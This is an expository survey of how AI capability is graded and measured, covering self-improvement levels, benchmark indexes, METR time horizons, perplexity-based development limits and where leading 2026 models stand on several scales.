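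The scale also measures how fast a system improves itself. The self-improvement coefficient, κ, is the change in the index divided by the resources spent:

κ = Δ*C* / Δ*R*

If the index *C* rises from 0.50 to 0.56 while an agent spends $10,000 on improving itself, κ is 0.006 per $1,000. Two systems with the same index can therefore differ in where they are heading. The levels combine κ with thresholds on the axes, and the main conditions are:

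| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| AAI-0: Fixed automation | Autonomy of 0.95 on scripted work, almost no planning, no self-revision |
| AAI-1: Language-model agent | Autonomy of 0.5 on bounded tasks, planning of 0.3, at least three tools, no self-revision |
| AAI-2: Self-improving AI | κ above zero for seven days in one domain; keeps 80% of its index for seven days without human repairs as the software around it changes |
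| AAI-3: "Baby AGI" | κ above a preset value in several domains; planning of 0.7, coordination of 0.5; finds and adopts a new type of tool that measurably helps |
| AAI-4: Full AGI | Matches human professionals in every group of tasks, at a competitive cost; planning of 0.9, coordination of 0.7; sustained self-improvement |
| AAI-5: Superintelligence | Beats teams of experts in every group of tasks by a statistically significant margin; self-improvement is not slowing in most of them |

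These conditions are much more precise than OpenAI's, but they do not fit the index well. AAI-0 and AAI-1 both require zero self-revision, and a zero on any one measure makes the whole index zero, so the index cannot distinguish a simple office script from a capable agent. Chojecki's illustration, which uses invented numbers, gives indexes of 0.13 and 0.40 to two systems with zero self-revision, although the formula gives 0 for both. Chojecki has not yet applied the scale to any real system.

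The margin required for superintelligence also depends on the number of tasks. Chojecki divides the average advantage over experts by its standard error and suggests a threshold of 2. Suppose a system's average advantage is 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across tasks. With 100 tasks, the result is 1 and the system fails. With 400 tasks, the result is 2 and it passes, because the evidence that it is better than the experts is stronger, even though its average advantage is the same.

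Chojecki also proves that an AAI-3 system will reach AAI-5 in finite time under certain assumptions, including that every axis still below its threshold gains at least a fixed amount per unit of resources. That assumption leaves little to prove about the axes, because a score that has to rise by 0.2 and gains at least 0.01 per unit will reach its threshold within 20 units. The assumption fails in Chalmers's example of self-improvement with shrinking gains, and the theorem does not establish which pattern real systems will follow.

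### Effect on AI research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures AI capability by the ability to do AI research. Its first milestone is an automated coder, which could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. Later milestones include a superhuman AI researcher, a superintelligent AI researcher and, finally, ASI. Hearing and vision count only if they help with the research.

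How much a milestone speeds up research depends on what else the work requires. If programming takes 40% of a research project's time and an automated coder makes it instantaneous, the other 60%, which might be spent waiting for experiments to run, remains, so research becomes only about 1.7 times faster.

Hendrycks and colleagues define a similar milestone, "Recursive AI", as AI that can do all AI research and development without human input and create much more advanced systems. They treat it as separate from AGI and think it could arrive before or after AGI.

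### Two systems, three rankings

A hypothetical lab agent works unsupervised for days at a time and has invented a better way to train language models. On the ten-ability test, it scores 9 out of 10 on six abilities but 0 on the other four, because it cannot see or hear, works slowly and stores no long-term memories. By comparison, a hypothetical assistant that only answers questions scores 7 on all ten.

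| Scheme | What it counts | Lab agent | Assistant | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's levels | Roles | Level 4, innovator | Level 2, reasoner | Lab agent |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Human mental abilities | 54% | 70% | Assistant |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Properties of agents | Autonomy 4, generality 3 | Autonomy 2, generality 4 | Neither |

None of these rankings is wrong. Someone choosing a general helper would be right to prefer the assistant. But a government worried about AI that rapidly improves AI should watch the lab agent, and a rule that applied only to systems scoring above 60% on the ten-ability test would not cover it.

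### Do the scales hide a disagreement about goals?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see differences like these as a reason to stop treating AGI as the main goal of AI research. They describe an "illusion of consensus", in which people appear to share a goal because they use the same word for it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance at economically valuable work, but the company's agreement with Microsoft reportedly defined it as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. Hendrycks and colleagues reject profit as a measure because the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

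Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also object when researchers present a choice of values as a purely technical decision. The weights in these schemes are an example. Musical judgement counts for 1% of the ten-ability total and physical skill for nothing, while Chojecki gives economic throughput the same weight as memory. No experiment could show that these weights are correct, because they depend on what people want AI to do.

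Defenders of graded levels answer that a good scale makes such disagreements explicit. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge that Morris and colleagues avoid the illusion of consensus by calling for research into the disagreements about goals, predictions and risks behind different definitions. They also accept that a standard like the one for self-driving cars could tie levels to specific risks, which would show what its designers wanted to protect.

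They still reject AGI as a goal, for two main reasons. They want researchers to pursue many specific goals, whereas AGI often appeals to people because it gives the field a single one. They also think the word encourages hype however carefully anyone defines it. If the field needs one overarching goal, they propose benefiting people.

Both reasons are stronger against aiming for AGI than against grading AI systems. A regulator can use a scale without wanting anyone to reach the top of it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, for example, suggest that agents at autonomy level 4 may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override them, and argue that full autonomy is not a desirable goal unless a system's abilities and effects are tightly limited.

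## Can capability be measured on a continuous scale?

A scheme with five or six levels puts very different systems on the same level and shows no gain until a system crosses the next threshold. To track progress between models, researchers use continuous measures instead. A capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. A time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any further training. In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed using pretraining loss to set limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which raises the question of whether any of these measures can show how far a system exceeds it.

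### One score from many benchmarks

Percentages on a single benchmark are useful for only a few years. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing gives 25%, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. Understanding AI puts the highest legitimate score at about 93%, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. MMLU therefore barely distinguishes GPT-4 from better models, or GPT-2 from guessing.

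The research group Epoch AI avoids this problem by joining many benchmarks of different difficulty into the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, traces it to a paper by Ho and colleagues, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The mathematics comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to compare people who have answered different exam questions. Each model has an ability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which is how sharply scores rise with ability. The formula is:

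Expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

When a model's ability equals the difficulty, its expected score is 50%. If *a* is 0.1, the expected score is 1 / (1 + *e*⁻¹), or 73%, when ability is ten points above the difficulty, and 88% when it is twenty points above.

A program estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together. It starts with guesses, compares the scores they imply with the real ones, and adjusts all the numbers until the differences are as small as possible. Models don't all have to take the same benchmarks, as long as there is enough overlap. Suppose two models have abilities of 150 and 160, and the slope is 0.1 throughout. On a benchmark of difficulty 100, their expected scores are 99.3% and 99.8%, which are too close to separate the models reliably. On a benchmark of difficulty 150, their expected scores are 50% and 73%.

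The index's zero and unit are conventions, like those of temperature in degrees Celsius. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction, because only the difference between them matters. Multiplying them all by ten also changes nothing if we divide every slope by ten. More than one version of the scale is in use. Epoch AI describes the frontier as rising by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, but it publishes scores on a scale with much smaller units, where Google's Gemini 3 Pro has 154.

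Within one version, equal steps mean the same thing anywhere on the scale. The formula makes the logarithm of the odds of success equal to *a*(*C* − *D*), so with a slope of 0.1, ten more points always multiply the odds by 2.7. This makes it meaningful to measure acceleration. Epoch AI finds that growth in the best score sped up by 90% in April 2024, around when companies began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

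However, the equal steps come from the choice of formula. Each benchmark covers only part of the scale and has its own slope, so someone could gradually stretch the upper part of the scale, adjust the slopes to match, and fit the same scores almost as well. The acceleration would then look larger, or smaller if the upper part were compressed instead.

The index has no mark for human level, but people could take the same benchmarks and receive a score. If a group of experts had an ability of 140 and a model had 160, the model would be expected to get 88% on a benchmark where the experts got 50%. But people and models find different things hard. A set of visual puzzles may be difficult for models and easy for children, so a single difficulty rating would not fit both groups. A person's score would therefore depend heavily on which benchmarks the testers chose.

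Ability is also hard to measure at the top of the scale. If a model gets full marks on everything, the formula gives no finite best estimate of its ability, and testers know only that it is above their hardest benchmark. Epoch AI's range for Gemini 3 Pro, 151.5 to 158.4, already extends further above the central estimate than below it. Measuring ability well beyond human level would require tasks that no person can do but whose answers people or computers can check, such as some unsolved problems in mathematics.

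### How long a task can a model do?

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, use a similar curve but take the difficulty of each task from outside the data. Their measure, the time horizon, comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password. One task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another. The longest take around 30 hours.
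2. They had people with relevant expertise attempt the tasks, and recorded how long the successful ones took. The timings they used came from over 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours.
3. They ran each model on the same tasks, about eight times per task according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.
4. For each model, they fitted a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, then found where the curve crosses 50%.

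If *t* is the human time and *h* is the model's horizon, the curve has the form:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

The steepness *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for 80% success is roughly five times shorter than the one for 50%, which corresponds to a *b* of about 0.6. A model with a one-hour horizon would then have an 80% chance on a 12-minute task, 36% on a two-hour task and 14% on an eight-hour task. The horizon does not measure the model's speed, so the model may finish an hour's human work in two minutes.

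In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) later revised the set of tasks and got almost the same long-run doubling time, 196.5 days.

Hours are easier to interpret than index points, but the result depends on who is timed. Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the people who maintained METR's software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. A model that can do a task that takes maintainers one hour can therefore be credited with a task of 5 to 18 hours if contractors are timed instead. The kind of work matters even more. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software tasks, and put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about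 two minutes.

### Running out of tasks

Time horizon estimates are much less precise for the newest models, because few test tasks are left that they cannot do. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the human times for the longest tasks were often guesses rather than measurements. The estimates have also become sensitive to small choices in the analysis. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while earlier models' horizons changed less.

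On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a major update for METR, which reports that models are quickly getting better at the skills used in AI research and that testers find those skills increasingly difficult to measure. METR added open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports weaker results on work that requires judgement. Models designed new tests of AI for METR, but its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

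That difference matters because a program scored every task in the original set. Reinforcement learning works best where success is easy to check, so a model's horizon on such tasks may grow faster than its ability to do a researcher's whole job. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both.

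Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is now enormous. One extrapolation, which converts capability index scores into time horizons, gives the best models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. Using data on the tasks that AI does inside OpenAI and Google, Naam finds that this is 133 times the horizon at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon at Google (about 9 minutes). METR did not measure the 26.7 hours directly, and, as Naam discusses, some of the tasks that employees gave to the AI may have been impossible. But even if these problems account for a factor of ten, the extrapolation would still be more than ten times too high for everyday research.

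The time horizon is measured in human working time, but no fixed point on it marks human-level ability. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, so a 50% success rate may be about as good as a skilled person's. More importantly, a task can be placed on the scale only if someone has finished it or testers can guess how long a person would need. A model could go from a day to a year on this scale by doing more of what people already do. The scale cannot measure what Bostrom calls quality superintelligence, because that would require tasks that no person could complete in any amount of time.

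### From loss to perplexity

Pretraining loss can be measured without human participants or a supply of harder tasks. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that researchers average the loss on each token over a text the model has not trained on to get the cross-entropy loss. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it.

Suppose a model gives the right tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, the cross-entropy loss (also called log-perplexity), is 0.77. Perplexity is *e* raised to that average, or 2.15. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens.

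In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki argues that this simple quantity is the best guide to where AI is heading. A good predictor is also a good compressor, since a file takes less space if a program can guess most of it. Pachocki thinks the many techniques that turn a language model into a useful product mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a vast amount of data.

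Pachocki published the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models on text from the company's source code, along with what the models could do. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, and about 0.76 for the point when models began to solve open mathematical problems. Perplexity therefore fell from 2.7 to 2.1, and the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token rose from 37% to 47%.

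Log-perplexity fell very unevenly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. TheZvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress over that period therefore came almost entirely from what it did after pretraining.

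Some of the unevenness could come from the measurement. Loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 225, but one tokenizer splits the file into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the losses per token are 0.90 and 1.13. TheZvi reports a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI also acknowledges that it used only a small amount of text. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that recent models may look better because developers train them on more code.

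### Limits based on loss

Pachocki wants AI companies to use loss to pace their progress. The companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the plan. They proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that any company wanting to pass a limit first have to show that its safeguards are adequate. The limits would change over time, and Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the measure.

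Loss has no useful human reference point. Language models became better than people at guessing the next token years ago, when they were still far worse than people at most work. The lowest achievable loss is also unknown. It can't be zero, because text is partly unpredictable. A programmer could have chosen a different name for a variable, for example. On OpenAI's text, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 removed 79% of the avoidable loss if the lowest achievable loss is 0.70, but only 39% if it is 0.40.

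Altman and Brockman would therefore have to translate each limit into abilities by observing what models at similar losses can do. This works for losses that models have already reached, but Altman and Brockman want to limit models that nobody has built. As the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked in response to OpenAI's chart, nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

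### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomes Pachocki's openness and shares the aim of preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

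Most importantly, loss leaves out reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan uses, which combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

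The first three models have losses between 0.902 and 0.904, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. With a slope of 0.1, a 22-point gap is the difference between 50% and 90% on the same benchmark. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

Ranking models by loss can even put them in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, at about 0.876, but o3 is more capable. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. A regulator who wants to keep AI below some level of ability needs an upper bound on what a model can do, but Kaplan concludes that loss usually gives only a lower bound.

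These examples come from 2024 and 2025, when the loss of OpenAI's models was hardly changing. Loss has fallen much faster in 2026, so it probably reflects more of the recent progress than it did then. But two models with the same loss can still differ greatly if one has had much more reinforcement learning.

A limit could also give companies a reason to pretrain smaller models and then use much more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be less safe. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could spend the waiting time finding better training methods and then advance quickly as soon as the limit rose.

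The two companies' figures are not directly comparable either. Each measured loss on its own data and in its own units, so Kaplan compares only the shapes of the curves. A common limit would require a shared test text and a measure that does not depend on the tokenizer, such as loss per character.

Limits on computing power are an alternative, but they have a similar weakness. Kaplan's article cites a disclosure by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 calculations, far below outside estimates. Better algorithms had produced much of the improvement that outsiders attributed to more hardware.

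### How much would a limit slow progress?

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much models can improve without a lower loss. Ivanov studied 19 open-weight models, which anyone can download and test, released between January 2025 and July 2026. All were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and they ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each base model, the version that exists before later training, on text from after the models' training data ended, and adjusted for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted an equation of this form:

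Index score = constant + *p* × log-perplexity + *q* × release date

The coefficient *q*, the annual gain among models with the same loss, was 6.9 index points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year. The gain at equal loss is 52% of that, with an interval from 35% to 75%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a gain of 6.9 points doubles the odds of success, and a gain of 13.3 points almost quadruples them.

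If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov points out that a slowdown of that size might still be worthwhile, and might even be the right amount. His results also reduce the worry about measuring loss on code, because he got almost the same answer with web pages and other kinds of text.

The 52% describes a period when companies were also free to improve pretraining. Under a limit, they would move people and computing power to reinforcement learning and to letting models work longer on each answer, so progress at a fixed loss could speed up. It could also slow down if those methods need steadily better pretrained models to keep producing gains. Ivanov doesn't claim to know which would happen, and he is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

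Pachocki's plan already allows for "other measurements", so he and Kaplan disagree mainly about how heavily to rely on loss. Kaplan would still share loss figures, but would base limits on a capability score taken after all training (such as the Epoch Capabilities Index), direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants independent auditors to work inside the companies, because outsiders cannot test a model that its developer has not released.

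## Where do the systems of 2026 stand, and why do the scales disagree?

The strongest publicly available AI models in December 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Recent results suggest that AI is at level 4 of OpenAI's five levels, but perhaps only at level 1 on DeepMind's scale, which goes up to 5. Neither company has assigned these levels itself.

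### Results above the experts

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

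Mathematicians had tried for 167 years without success, so the comparison with human experts on this task is about as clear as it could be. But Alpöge and Claude produced the proof together. Alpöge guided the approach until, in a remark that TheZvi quotes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". We also can't infer from one success on a famous problem how often Claude would prove a hard theorem alone.

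Progress has been easier to follow on ARC-AGI-3, a test from the nonprofit ARC Prize. It puts a system into unfamiliar turn-based games, and the system has to work out the rules and the goal by exploring. People can solve all of the games. Leading models scored under 1% when the test launched in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. TheZvi reports November scores of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 79% for Claude Fable 5.2.

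All of these later scores come from ARC Prize's standard harness, the program that connects a model to the games. It carries forward whatever notes the model keeps. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, and GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 100%, with a different harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the near-perfect September result to the harness. That goes too far, since 62.7% on the standard harness was already a record. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, but the other is arguably fairer for comparing a model with people, because people remember their reasoning between moves.

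The result also depends on the model's reasoning effort. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. Maximum effort also cost less, about $26,000 compared with $48,000, because the model finished games in fewer actions.

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of the games' levels. This result doesn't show that it outperforms experts. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called success on the test impressive but no proof of AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) expected the model to perform best where answers can be verified and to have many problems with open-ended work in the real world.

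### Results below an ordinary worker

Some of the failures of autumn 2026 were on much easier tasks. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) describes a test of seven chatbots by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web interface.

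Models also differ greatly in how often they guess instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this as a share of the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. In November the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October it was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

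Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, the first model answers wrongly 59% of the time, giving about 24 wrong answers and declining 16 questions. The second answers wrongly only 4% of the time, giving about two wrong answers and declining 38. A benchmark that counts only correct answers gives both models 60%, although the second would be far safer for a doctor or lawyer to use.

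Physical tasks are harder still. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. With so few episodes, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 51% to 70%.

AI companies have also measured their models on their own staff's work. OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The results varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a 79% success rate at monitoring training runs but a 75% failure rate at inference coding (writing the software that runs finished models for users).

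### Where the scales put them

| Scale | Placement by the scheme's designers | Inferred placement, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's five levels | Level 1, close to level 2 (July 2024) | Level 4, Innovators |
| DeepMind's Levels of AGI | Level 1, Emerging (2023) | Level 1 if "most tasks" means nearly all; at least level 2 if it means half |
| OECD indicators | Levels 2 and 3 across nine abilities (late 2024) | Higher for problem solving; still below level 5 for physical skills |

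OpenAI's own placements of its systems are old. Quartz reported in 2024 that executives put the company at level 1, while a spokesperson called it close to level 2, "Reasoners". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later described level 2 as emerging with o1, the company's first reasoning model, according to Maginative's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path*.

The case for level 3, "Agents", is now fairly strong. Quartz described that level as AI that can act on a user's behalf for several days. In September 2026 OpenAI announced, in the first of its *Research acceleration* reports (2026), that it had an automated research intern, meaning a system that people can give clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. In the November figures, however, the agents still failed more than half of much shorter tasks, so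 being able to do multi-day tasks does not mean doing them reliably.

Level 4 has a looser condition, which Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) describes as "AI that can aid in invention". Helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis clearly qualifies, but AlphaFold, a narrow system, arguably met the condition years ago. Level 5 requires AI that can do the work of an organization, and the evidence does not show that current systems can. At OpenAI itself, people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system.

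OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has made a larger claim without using the levels. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September, he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, as Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, compares the claim with the test in OpenAI's charter, which is outperforming people at most economically valuable work. An agent that fails 54% of tasks lasting two to four hours is weak evidence for that, even though some of the tasks may have been impossible. But Brockman was not really applying the charter's test. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report that Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

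DeepMind's scale is harder to apply because it ranks systems by percentile among skilled adults, and none of these results is a percentile. If a system must reach a level on only half of all tasks, the leading models are probably Competent or better. If it must do so on nine tasks in ten, their level depends on their weaker results. The scale also counts knowing when to ask for help, and a model that guesses on 59% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly is poor at that. Emerging is therefore a defensible rating for GPT-6.2 Astra under the nine-in-ten requirement. The robot test doesn't count against it, because the scale leaves out physical tasks.

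The OECD's indicators include physical skills, so the robot test is relevant to them. Its results suggest a rating below level 5, the human level, although the test used a language model in a simulation, which is not the best robot available. The field has surely moved up in problem solving since late 2024. But the scale ends at level 5, so even the Riemann proof could not take the field any higher.

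The three scales disagree mainly because they treat the same uneven results differently. OpenAI's ladder rates a system by the best thing it can do. DeepMind's scale, on the strict reading, rates it close to its worst performance. The OECD rates each ability separately. If next year's models proved ten more famous theorems but made as many mistakes about voting as today's models do, their levels on the first two scales would stay the same, and only one or two of the OECD's nine ratings could change.

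### How one level misleads

A single level is a good guide to performance only if performance is similar across tasks. OpenAI's overall figure is 46%, but agents succeed at monitoring 79% of the time and at inference coding 25% of the time. A manager who relied on the overall figure would give agents too little monitoring and too much inference coding. If a project needs one task of each kind, and success on one does not affect success on the other, the chance of completing both is 0.79 × 0.25, or about 20%.

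The unevenness follows a rough pattern in which models do best where a computer can check the answer, as Marcus expected. When Naam compared the same models at 80% success, the task lengths implied by benchmarks were still 33 times those the models managed in everyday research at OpenAI, and 41 times at Google.

Weak areas can improve too. METR's staff found none of the tests that models designed for them useful, but according to Newsroom America, they rate the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. A jagged profile therefore describes a model at one moment, and users have to keep checking where the weak spots are.

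### Why tests run out first

Telling an Expert system from an Exceptional or Superhuman one requires tasks that separate the best people from each other, and most benchmarks don't have enough of them. ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case because people can solve every game, so a perfect score doesn't distinguish a system that matches people from one far above them. Counting actions allows a little more comparison, but if a game takes at least 20 actions, no system can finish it in fewer.

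Harder questions only postpone the problem. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the best model scored 13.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many subjects, when the test appeared in early 2025. By April 2026 the best score was 44.7%. In November Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, but the model used tools, so the comparison is inexact. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in ARC Prize's annual competition rose from 24% to 91% in one year.

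A benchmark loses precision well before any model scores 100%. On the S-shaped curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, the information one question gives about a model's ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a correct answer. This product is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and 0.0099 when *p* is 99%, so testers would need about 25 times as many questions to measure a model at 99% as precisely as one at 50%. At that level, a few errors in the answer key would matter more than the real differences between models.

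METR faced this problem early in 2026, when its time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 depended on a few long tasks. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could change the estimate from about 14.5 hours to eight or 20. Longer tasks would help, but METR pays human testers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Two attempts at each of 50 such tasks would cost at least $800,000 and take 16,000 hours of skilled work. New models could make the results obsolete before the testers finished.

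Unsolved problems avoid the need for human baselines, but they make poor levels on a scale. Nobody knows in advance how hard an open problem is, and once someone publishes a solution, later models can learn it from their training data.

### Does "smarter than humans" mean anything?

Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, argued in his 2017 Technium essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. If it were, he writes, we could rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and nobody has found such an order. He thinks of a mind as a bundle of abilities, each with its own scale. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than people at most other things.

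Tests of language models seem to support the opposite view, because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) examined this pattern in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. That single sum captured about 80% of the variation.

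To see how strong that is, suppose there are *k* benchmarks, every pair has the same correlation *r*, and all the scores are in standard units. The best single sum then captures this share of the variation:

Share = (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

With eight unrelated benchmarks, *r* is zero and the share is 12.5%. A share of 80% requires a correlation of about 0.77 between every pair. Correlations this high are why one capability index can predict results on many tests fairly well, which Kelly's argument gives no reason to expect.

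But a strong correlation doesn't make intelligence one thing. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age, and among ten-year-olds alone the link almost disappears. Newer models likewise tend to use more computing power and data, which improves many abilities at once. Models of about the same strength can still differ sharply. Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis's overall index in October and GPT-6.2 Astra took second in November, but when it failed to find the right answer, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed more than five times as often as Gemini 4 Carbon. The correlation is also among language models trained on similar text, so it would not help anyone rank an octopus or compare a model with a person.

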